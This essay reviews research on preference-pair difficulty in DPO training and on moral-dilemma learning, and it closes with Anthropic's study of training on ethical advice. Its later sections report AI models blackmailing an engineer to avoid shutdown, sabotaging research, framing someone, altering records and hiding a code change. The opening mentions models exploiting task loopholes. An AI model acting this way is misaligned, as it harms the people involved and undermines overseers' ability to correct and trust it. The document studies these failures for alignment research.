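Developers will notice some loopholes only after the model finds them. When the model suddenly starts passing a task it has always failed, someone should read the successful attempts. For example, if the assistant now offers a £35 journey that reaches York at 8:40, the developer should look up the train to check that the journey is real.

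## Easy and hard preference pairs

When no program can check an answer, a developer can train a model on preference pairs, in which a person or another model has marked one of two answers as better. Public collections hold tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs, and researchers disagree about which ones to keep. Gao and colleagues got better results by dropping the hardest pairs. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept only the hardest tenth and often got better results than with the whole collection. Both teams used UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 pairs, and trained models with DPO, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

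### Dropping the hardest half

Gao and colleagues measured each pair's difficulty with models that had not trained on it. They split the collection at random into two halves, trained a model with DPO on each half, and calculated its loss on the other half. They did this three times, producing six models and three losses for every pair, and ranked the pairs by average loss. Models still order a pair with a high average loss wrongly, or only just correctly, after training on thousands of others.

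They then trained four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and on a smaller collection called Argilla. Some runs used all the pairs in random order, some used them all from easy to hard, and some used only the easiest 50 or 60% in random order. In the easy-to-hard runs, the models got worse once they reached the hard pairs. Shuffling the easy pairs gave much the same results as sorting them, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard ones.

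Larger models benefited from more of the hard pairs. When Qwen2.5 models were trained on Argilla, performance peaked with the easiest 64% of the pairs for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion model and 81% for the 14-billion model. Each figure is the peak of a curve fitted to scattered results from ten runs, so the upward trend is more believable than the exact percentages.

This work led to Selective DPO, which trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. Gao and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares the trained model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4-Turbo's. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins. Judge models tend to pick long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate that adjusts for this.

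| Training | Mistral-7B, length-controlled | Mistral-7B, raw | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 8.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| DPO on all pairs | 15.1% | 12.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 24.9% | 25.3% |

Selective DPO tends to make answers longer, which Gao and colleagues list as a limitation. Controlling for length reduces its advantage over ordinary DPO from 16.4 points to 12.0 for Mistral and from 9.8 to 6.7 for Llama.

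### Training on the hardest tenth

Qi and colleagues measured difficulty with a Llama 3 model that had already been through preference training. For each pair, they calculated the reward gap, which is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. They ranked the pairs from the lowest gap to the highest, kept the first tenth, and used it to train other models. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 2.6% before DPO:

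| Collection | Number of pairs | Hardest tenth | Random tenth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

A random tenth did nearly as well as all the pairs, and on Skywork it did better. Much of the hardest tenth's apparent success therefore shows only that this model didn't need the other nine-tenths. Choosing the hardest pairs instead of random ones added about one point to the win rate. With 805 questions, a win rate near 17% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so any one of these differences could be due to chance. But the hardest tenth beat the random tenth on all four collections, by both the raw and the length-controlled win rate.

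Qi and colleagues also used the selected pairs to train reward models, which score answers. They tested these models on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The paper reports that models trained on the hardest tenth of the pairs beat those trained on the full collection in over 67.5% of cases, but its table shows wins in only 11 of 20 (55%).

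Training on the hardest tenth of the pairs gave a higher overall score than training on the full collection for SHP, but a lower one for the other three collections. In all four, it raised scores on safety questions and lowered them on reasoning. The largest drop in reasoning was on Skywork, where accuracy was 61%, compared with 84% after training on the full collection.

On SHP, narrowing the selection from the hardest 10% of pairs to the hardest 5% lowered overall accuracy from 70.6% to 62.8%. A shortage of data probably isn't the reason, because 5% of SHP is still about 19,000 pairs, and the hardest 10% of UltraFeedback gave 73.3% with about 6,000. It is more likely that many of the hardest SHP pairs are bad.

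### How strongly a hard pair pulls

In DPO, each pair's gradient has a weight of σ(−gap), where σ is the logistic function:

| Reward gap | 2 | 0 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Suppose a charity asks a model to improve an email that says "Every penny goes to the children", and attaches accounts that show 30% going to salaries. The preferred answer points out the discrepancy, and the rejected answer only polishes the prose. If the model in training favours the polished email and the gap is −2, the pair gets a weight of 0.88. The developer wants a high weight here, since the model has something to learn. But if an annotator swapped the labels by mistake and the model already favours the honest answer, the gap and the weight can be the same, so the weight doesn't distinguish a model's error from an annotator's.

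A few wrong labels can therefore have a large effect. If 90 correctly labelled pairs each have a gap of 2, their weights add up to 10.7. The weights of ten mislabelled pairs, each with a gap of −2, add up to 8.8, so 10% of the data accounts for 45% of the total weight.

Qi and colleagues justify their method by wrongly stating that the weight peaks at one half when the gap is zero. The weight keeps rising towards 1 as the gap becomes more negative, and their own derivation gives that limit two lines later. They set negative gaps aside because well-labelled data shouldn't produce them. But their method ranks pairs by the signed gap, so the pairs that the selector model gets wrong by the widest margin come first. If the selector orders fewer than 90% of a collection correctly, it gets every pair in the hardest tenth wrong.

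The argument also applies when one model measures the gaps and another is trained. When the second model starts DPO, every pair has a weight of one half, whatever gaps the first model measured.

A large weight makes a pair pull harder, but the pull may be in an unhelpful direction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measure the direction with an influence function:

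$$\text{IF}(d)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\nabla\ell(v)\cdot\nabla\ell(d)$$

Here d is a training pair, V is a set of validation pairs held back from training, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on a pair. If the influence is positive, a small training step on d lowers the average loss on the validation pairs. A mislabelled pair often has a negative influence because its gradient points against their average gradient.

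Training on pairs with medium influence gave the steadiest improvement in validation loss. Pairs with the highest influence lowered the loss at first but then raised it, a sign of overfitting, and pairs with low influence raised it throughout. Calculating every gradient takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues estimate influence from the reward gap and from how much a pair's loss falls when a copy of the model trains on the validation set. Keeping only the pairs in the middle range on both measures worked better than training on all the data. They also stress that a pair can help one model and harm another.

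### Wrong labels and close calls

Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs are not necessarily mislabelled. To test this, they swapped the labels on the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs, and performance still fell when training reached them. This is a weak test because if a quarter of those pairs had wrong labels, swapping them all would correct that quarter but mislabel the other three-quarters.

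Correcting only the labels that conflicted with a separate reward model's scores gave more informative results. This raised the raw win rate of ordinary DPO from 12.5% to 13.1% for Mistral and from 15.5% to 15.9% for Llama, far less than Selective DPO did. The reward model may have missed some errors, but wrong labels don't seem to explain most of the benefit of dropping hard pairs.

The very hardest pairs include obvious labeling mistakes. In one, the task is to decide whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a text. The reply labeled as better is a gushing one that starts "Oh my gosh!" and never picks an option, while the rejected reply is "Yes." In the easiest pairs, the rejected answers are full of giggling and bouncing, so a model that has learned to avoid that style will be marked wrong on the World Cup pair. Pairs near the 60% mark have correct labels but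 require skills such as long addition or translation from Japanese into Filipino.

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues ruled out wrong labels by treating one reward model's scores as the truth. Hard pairs were then those with two almost equally good answers. Easier pairs still gave better results for reward models, DPO and GRPO, especially with smaller base models. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute. The advantage remained when the researchers added noise to the scores.

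Human annotators are also more likely to mislabel close pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person picks the better answer with probability σ(difference in reward). If the difference is 2, they pick the worse answer 12% of the time, but if it is 0.2, they do so 45% of the time. *Less is More* (2025) also recommends pairs with large margins, because noisy labels shrink the parameters that a model learns. For example, if 20% of the labels on a certain kind of pair are wrong, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.4, while with 5% wrong it is lowest at 2.9. Annotators may also disagree because their values differ, in which case neither label is a mistake.

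Even a correct label doesn't show why one answer is better. If two replies to the charity differ in one figure and a dozen phrases, the model may learn from the phrasing instead of the figure. Erroneous examples helped students more when the materials explained the error, but a preference pair includes no explanation.

These results suggest separating two kinds of margin. The explicit margin is how much better the preferred answer is according to people or a reward model. The implicit margin is the reward gap according to the model being trained. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) notes that earlier work found benefits from large explicit margins and from small implicit ones, though the two rules often conflict on the same pair. A pair with a large explicit margin and a small implicit one has a clear answer that the model hasn't learned yet, as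 in the charity example with correct labels.

A small implicit margin can also be a sign that the explicit label is wrong. In one pair from the same paper, a reward model had scored a wrong answer higher than a correct one. The language model's implicit rewards were −8.9 for the wrong answer and −3.4 for the correct one, a gap of −5.5. The DPO formula gives this pair a weight of 0.996, almost the maximum, even though it trains the model toward the wrong answer.

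### Hard prompts

A prompt can be hard even when the choice between the answers is easy. If a tenant asks which of two clauses in a forty-page lease takes priority, writing a good answer takes skill, but anyone can reject an off-topic reply. A request for a birthday greeting is easy to answer, but two good replies may be almost impossible to rank. *Layer-wise Gradient Disentanglement* found signs of this distinction inside models. During DPO, prompt complexity mainly affected updates to the lower layers, while uncertainty about the preference affected the upper ones.

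Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, studied hard prompts in self-play, where a model writes the answers for its own preference pairs. The model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best as the preferred answer and the worst as the rejected one. To measure a prompt's difficulty, they averaged the reward of ten answers and counted a low average as hard. These are the AlpacaEval 2 results for a Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters:

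| Prompts used for training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 10.9% | 1,115 |
| Hardest quarter | 24.2% | 18.8% | 1,502 |
| As many from the other three-quarters | 29.5% | 32.1% | 2,112 |

Hard prompts helped, but easier ones helped more. Part of the difference comes from length, since the gap shrinks from 13 points in the raw rate to 5 in the length-controlled rate.

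Training on only the easiest 30% of prompts gave a length-controlled win rate of 38.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 34.4% for all prompts and 33.5% for a random 30%. Xiao and colleagues found that 30% was the best share by testing several on the same benchmark, so this result somewhat overstates the benefit. On Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark of difficult user requests, the advantage over all prompts was smaller, with 40.1% compared with 38.8%.

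They also tried to make the hard prompts useful, but ordering the prompts from easy to hard didn't help, and neither did picking the preferred answer from 20 attempts or taking it from a 70-billion-parameter model. They concluded that the capacity of the model being trained was the limit. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a stronger model, learned about equally well from hard and easier prompts (34.3% and 34.8%). It has as many parameters as the Tulu model, so "capacity" here must include what a model has learned in earlier training, and a developer can't determine it from the parameter count.

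A prompt may have a low average reward for reasons other than difficulty. If a reward model penalises bad news, a prompt whose honest answer is "Your claim is too late" will get low scores however well the model replies. A filter that keeps only easy prompts, as judged by average reward, could then remove many of the prompts that call for candour.

### Hard pairs as demonstrations

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) agree that hard pairs harm DPO but find a use for them. They measured difficulty by the gap between the ratings a language model gave the two answers when the dataset was made. When they trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs at a time, win rates fell as the ratings got closer.

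They attribute the harm to likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both answers less likely. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even as the preferred answer loses probability. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, then with β at 0.1 the gap rises from 0 to 0.16 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.616. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse than both. Displacement is more likely when the two answers are similar, because lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other.

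Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because it only raises the probability of the preferred answer. Pang and colleagues therefore used DPO on pairs with clearly different ratings, from easy to hard, and then used the preferred answers from the 7,387 closest pairs as ordinary demonstrations. They call the method MixDPO. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
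|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |

MixDPO was clearly best on AlpacaEval 2 but worse than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard. It was also sensitive to how many pairs it used as demonstrations, and which ones. Using about 30,000 pairs this way cut the raw win rate to 2.6%, lower than before any preference training. Swapping the hardest tenth with the next hardest tenth cut the length-controlled rate from 14.4% to 8.7%. Using every preferred answer as a demonstration, without DPO, gave win rates below 3%. A small number of close pairs may therefore be useful as demonstrations, but demonstrations can't replace comparisons.

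### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What makes an example hard | What measures it | Examples used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | High DPO loss | Models trained on the rest of the collection | Easiest 50% | Better than all pairs |
| Qi and colleagues | Low or negative reward gap | A separate model that already had preference training | Hardest 10% | Better than a random 10%, and often better than all pairs |
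| Wibisono and colleagues | Answers of similar quality | A reward model treated as correct | Easiest 20% | Often as good as all pairs or better |
| Pang and colleagues | Similar ratings | A language model's ratings | All, with the hardest as demonstrations | Better than DPO on one benchmark, worse on another |
| Xiao and colleagues | Low average reward for a prompt | A reward model | Easiest 30% of prompts | Better than all prompts |

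Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "hard". Wibisono and colleagues, like Pang and colleagues, call a pair hard when its answers are about equally good. Qi and colleagues call it hard when a model fails to favour the preferred answer, even though that answer may be much better than the other.

That doesn't reconcile Gao and colleagues with Qi and colleagues, because their measures are almost the same. A single model would rank the pairs in the same order by DPO loss as by reward gap. But the two groups used different models to measure the pairs. Gao and colleagues' models had been trained on the other half of the same collection, so pairs that conflict with the rest of it had a high loss. Qi and colleagues' selector had its own earlier training, so a negative gap means that it ranks the two responses in the opposite order from the collection's label. If the labels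 are usually right, those pairs could correct real weaknesses, but no one has checked how often they are right.

The amount of data doesn't explain the conflict either. For demonstrations, Liu and colleagues found that small datasets should contain easier examples, but here the smaller selection was harder.

Qi and colleagues tested a version of Selective DPO, Gao and colleagues' method, and it did about as well as random selection. But this comparison is inconclusive, because they let the method use only 10% of the data, while Gao and colleagues recommend at least half and warn that using too few easy pairs also gives poor results. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as choosing pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which is not how Selective DPO works.

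A better experiment would use the same collection of pairs and the same model throughout. Researchers would rank the pairs with both kinds of selector, then train on the easiest, middle and hardest tenths of each ranking and on a random tenth, and do the same with halves. They would repeat each run several times and have people recheck a sample of labels from every group. If the hardest tenth had mostly correct labels under one selector and mostly wrong ones under the other, that would explain much of the difference in their results.

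### What win rates leave out

Most of these conclusions depend on win rates, which can change a lot with the test set-up. Gao and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 18.2% for ordinary DPO on Llama-3-8B, a figure they took from an earlier paper. When Pang and colleagues tested the model released by that paper's team with a newer judge, it got only 9.4%. Selective DPO fell further, from 24.9% to 8.9%, but Pang and colleagues had retrained that model, so the retraining may be partly responsible. On a version of Llama already trained to follow instructions, Selective DPO got 3.3% and ordinary DPO got 19.5%.

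A win rate also measures what a judge likes, which may have little to do with honesty or safety. A judge that sees only the charity's request and two polished emails might prefer the warmer email, even if it repeats the false claim. A judge can also prefer a reply with an invented source to one that admits there is no good evidence.

Gao and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Selective DPO scored slightly lower than ordinary DPO on three of the four models, including Mistral (52.0% against 53.1%), although its win rate on Mistral was more than twice as high. In Pang and colleagues' tests of Llama-3-8B, a DPO variant called SimPO had the best TruthfulQA score, at 59.4%, but its length-controlled win rate was only 6.8%. MixDPO had the best win rate and scored 55.5% on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA is a limited test of honesty, since a model that answers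 its questions correctly can still flatter users.

Dropping hard pairs can also weaken a model's other skills. Mistral's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, was 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Some answers were correct but written in a conversational style that the scoring program didn't accept. Using the easiest 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models lost much less.

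A developer who wants pairs that teach honesty should therefore choose between selections of pairs by testing how honest the resulting models are. For the charity case, the test could use 200 new emails, half of them accurate, with accounts attached. The developer would train one copy of the model on each selection, then count how often each copy points out a false claim and how often it objects to a true one.

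## Hard ethical cases

Only one of the charity's two emails was honest, so a careful annotator could label that pair correctly. Careful people disagree about other moral questions. Teachers have long used such questions in class, and for a time many psychologists believed that children learn most from moral arguments slightly above their own level. Developers now also train models on ethical dilemmas, with promising results, though the difficulty of the dilemmas may not be the reason.

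### Arguments one stage above

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg assessed people's moral reasoning with stories like one that Kohlberg, in *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, told to an audience in 1971. A woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist charges $2,000 for a drug that might save her. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half of that. The druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg cared less about whether people approved than about their reasons, which he sorted into six stages:

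| Stage | What matters | A possible argument about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishment | He'll go to prison |
| 2 | Self-interest and fair exchange | She would do the same for him |
| 3 | Approval of others | A good husband would do it |
| 4 | Duty and social order | Nobody would be safe if desperate people could steal |
| 5 | The social contract | Laws exist to protect people, and this one fails her |
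| 6 | Universal principles | Anyone's life matters more than anyone's property |

Kohlberg claimed that people in every culture climb the same steps, and that contact with more mature thinkers helps them climb.

In 1966, his colleague Elliot Turiel ran the first experiment on this. Children heard conflicting arguments about a dilemma, with the arguments set one stage below their own reasoning, one stage above or two stages above. *A test of the effects of reinforcement and cognitive conflict* (Doornink, 1972) reports that arguments one stage above changed the children's judgements most. But the final test reused stories from the first one, so the children may have changed their answers to those stories without changing how they reasoned.

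In *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion*, Berkowitz raises a more serious problem. The children who heard the higher arguments hardly advanced. The control group slipped back, and Turiel counted the difference between the groups as a gain. The children also had only one session, and such advances normally take years.

Later experiments gave mixed results. Charles Keasey found that arguments one stage above a person's own worked best when he tested people a day later, but had no advantage after two weeks. In 1982, Lawrence Walker reported that children advanced as much after hearing arguments two stages above their own as one stage above, though those who advanced moved up only one stage. One stage may therefore be how far people move at a time, rather than how far above their own stage an argument has to be.

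Berkowitz and two colleagues had pairs of undergraduates discuss dilemmas five times over about two months. Students developed most when their partner was about a third of a stage ahead, and less when the gap was two-thirds of a stage or more. This is the best evidence for an ideal gap, and it resembles Vygotsky's idea of a zone just beyond what a learner can do alone. It may not conflict with Walker's result, because these students argued with a real person, while the children in Walker's study heard prepared arguments.

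### What happened in the discussions

Moshe Blatt and Kohlberg reported in 1975 that discussing dilemmas in classrooms could speed up moral development. Berkowitz read the published transcripts and found that Blatt mostly pointed out contradictions, exaggerated what students had said and raised complications. Blatt seldom gave students arguments one stage above their own, though educators often described the method that way. Middle-class children gained almost as much from discussions with no leader.

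In *Secondary School Moral Discussion Programmes Led by Social Studies Teachers* (Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues, 1977), ordinary teachers led the discussions, and students advanced in some classrooms but not in others. Classes did better when they held more discussions and when their students were at a wider mixture of stages of moral reasoning. The classroom studies therefore support repeated argument with people who reason differently much more than they support matching each argument to a student's level.

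James Rest, another of Kohlberg's colleagues, tested whether people understand arguments above their own stage. About half understood the next stage up. Among those who already used some higher-stage reasoning, 84% understood arguments above their main stage, compared with 30% of the others. People also tended to rate the highest-stage arguments as best, even when they didn't understand them. In a later study, participants preferred lower-stage arguments when the researchers worded those more elaborately. Annotators and judge models could likewise reward a moral argument because it sounds sophisticated.

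### Objections to the stages

If Kohlberg's higher stages aren't better, a teacher has no reason to lead students towards them. *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgment* (Kunka, 1985) reports good evidence that people progress from stage 1 to stage 4, but only weak evidence that they move from stage 4 to stage 5. Kohlberg stopped scoring stage 6 because he couldn't find people who had reached it. In *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein tested 234 people with a questionnaire based on the stages and found no clear evidence that the stages come in a particular order.

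The psychologists Robert Hogan and Nicholas Emler argued that stages 4 and 5 simply reflect conservative and liberal politics, and that Kohlberg had put his own politics at the top. Emler and colleagues then asked people to answer the questionnaire as someone with radical views would. If stage 5 required more mature reasoning, people at stage 4 shouldn't have been able to fake stage 5 answers. According to Kunka, the results appeared to favour the political explanation.

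*A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* lists other objections, including that the theory is biased against women, favours some cultures over others, and confuses morality with social convention. The objection about women has held up less well, because a 1984 review found that the evidence didn't support the claim that the sexes reach different stages.

Hogan and Emler also objected that Kohlberg's stories set one principle against another, while everyday moral conflicts more often set a principle against something a person wants. A person can reason well about Heinz and still cheat on their expenses. In a survey that Kohlberg cites, 75% of American adults said it was wrong to steal the drug, though most said they might do it. A model may show a similar gap between judgment and action if it discusses blackmail sensibly in an essay but resorts to it when it has a goal to pursue.

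### When annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two preference collections that had kept each annotator's judgement. They counted a pair as contested if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the contested pairs to find out why people had disagreed:

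| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request was unclear | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a disagreement can have several causes. Errors contributed to only about a fifth of these disagreements, but most of the rest were about style. These collections therefore show that disagreement usually doesn't come from error, but they show little about how people disagree on ethics. Classifying the causes also takes judgement, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same pairs.

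Standard training hides such disagreement. If three of four annotators prefer the first answer, training on all four choices limits the reward gap between the answers, just as some wrong labels would. Training only on the majority label keeps widening the gap. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on contested pairs as on agreed ones, even when trained on every annotator's choice. Models that predicted a range of scores for each answer better distinguished the two kinds of pair.

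In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 107 value-laden prompts in Malaysia. For each prompt, three of the 20 participants judged whether each of three answers was acceptable. At least two answers each had majority support for 79% of the prompts. For example, someone who asks when Malaysia became independent could reasonably be told 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

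The figure of 79% is less informative than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the answers. If each judgement had been an independent coin toss with a 65% chance of "acceptable", about 80% of the prompts would have had more than one answer with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they were applying different but sensible standards.

Some annotators may have no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer survey questions they have never thought about, and answer differently when asked again. When they removed the least consistent annotators from the data they studied, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much the verdict can depend on who is labelling, but not that the new majority was right. Consistent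 annotators can also interpret the same word differently, as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.

Experts don't necessarily resolve hard ethical cases. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that specialists who judged AI answers about mental health disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, which averaging their scores can't reconcile. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) recommends separating disagreement that follows a pattern from random variation, since a model can learn only the patterned kind.

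### Pairs with no agreed answer

Suppose a man asks whether he should tell his brother that the brother's fiancée once had an affair. One answer advises him to tell, the other advises him to stay out of it, and annotators split evenly. If the model has no information about who is labelling, the lowest average loss it can reach on such pairs is ln 2, or 0.693, which is the loss at the start of DPO. Adding parameters or training for longer doesn't lower this limit. Either might let the model get below it on the training pairs by memorizing individual labels, but that wouldn't help with new questions.

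This pair's reward gap makes it look as hard as a pair that the model could learn from. To tell the two kinds of pair apart, a developer needs several annotators per pair and should ask some of them again a few weeks later. If the annotators change their answers at random, their labels are weak evidence of anyone's values. If their answers stay the same, the developer can ask what would change them. Some annotators might say that it depends on whether the affair happened during the engagement. In that case, the request is unclear, and a good reply could be to ask when the affair happened.

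If the annotators still disagree once they have the details, the developer can change the replies they compare. Annotators on both sides would probably reject a reply that invents a legal duty to tell, or one that assumes the affair is still going on. Both sides might accept a reply that explains what the brother could lose either way and leaves the decision to the man. Pairing that reply with either of the first two would give a clear label, although the question is just as difficult.

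### Training on advice and reasons

Anthropic tested training on ethical dilemmas after its Claude 4 models behaved badly in fictional scenarios. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that an engineer who is having an affair is about to shut it down. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research, or framed someone for a crime in scenarios like this.

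The first training set contained about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model resisted the temptation, but training on it helped only a little. For the second set, a model wrote new replies under an instruction to think carefully, act openly and oppose deception, and the instruction was removed before training. The model resisted in both sets, but in the second it was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation. In one example, it explains that altering performance data would be falsification, and plans to object through proper channels.

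In the third kind of data, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight.

| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
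| Advice on difficult dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as about 28 times as much data on scenarios similar to the test, even though the model had to apply what it learned from conversations with a user to situations where it acted on its own. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for avoiding misaligned behaviour on a broader automated test. Training on temptations similar to those in the test had mainly improved behaviour in scenarios like the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

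### Was it the difficulty?

To make the advice data, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write a dilemma based on part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Claude then improved the dilemma, drafted a reply and rewrote that reply to fit the constitution more closely. Without the improvements to the dilemmas, the rate of harmful actions was 2%, too close to 1% to distinguish. Without the final rewriting of the replies, it was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so hard questions with mediocre answers taught the model very little.

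The experiments didn't compare hard questions with easy ones, so they can't show whether the difficulty helped. They also don't completely separate the effect of teaching reasons from the effect of teaching conduct, because the instruction that produced more ethical reasoning also told the model to leave final decisions to people. The replies may have taught that rule as well as the reasons for it.

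In one variation, the researchers made the examples harder by putting an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved replies and leaving it there during training. This reduced misbehaviour further. A good reply is presumably less likely after such an instruction, so the loss is higher and the weights change more. This resembles the experiment in which hiding examples from a network made it store more in its weights. The added difficulty is useful because the model has to behave well despite the instruction. A more obscure dilemma wouldn't necessarily have that effect.

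A developer could test the effects of difficulty and reasons separately with four sets of advice. Two would use easy questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet, and two would use hard ones, such as whether to report a friend who is claiming benefits while working. Within each pair, one set would give only recommendations and the other would give the same recommendations with reasons. Because reasons make the answers longer, the developer should also add a set with padding of the same length. The final test should have the model act on its own, and should include harmless requests to check that it doesn't raise ethical concerns needlessly.

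### Reasons in documents and stories

Models can learn reasons from documents and stories as well as from advice. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well, some of which describe the character's thoughts. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. This fits the finding in *Alignment Pretraining* that documents about well-behaved AI systems reduce misaligned answers. When Kutasov and colleagues turned the documents about the constitution into questions and answers, models learned the facts less well.

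The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging. But that training was meant to make the model harmless, so it was a weaker test of whether the benefits last than training on something unrelated, such as tax law, would have been.

All these results come from one company's models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the methods work. They also warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. In later simulations of models at work, Anthropic found other failures, such as an agent that altered records and one that hid a code change.

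The method also leaves open who decides what good advice is. The final rewriting step worked because Claude had a document to follow, and that document settles questions annotators might disagree on. Hogan and Emler's complaint about Kohlberg could apply here too, since a reply may count as better reasoned partly because it shares the values of whoever wrote the standard. A developer could check this by showing the rewritten advice to people who disagree about the dilemma. If those who would have decided differently still find the reasons fair and the facts correct, a model trained on the advice probably learns more than its authors' opinions.
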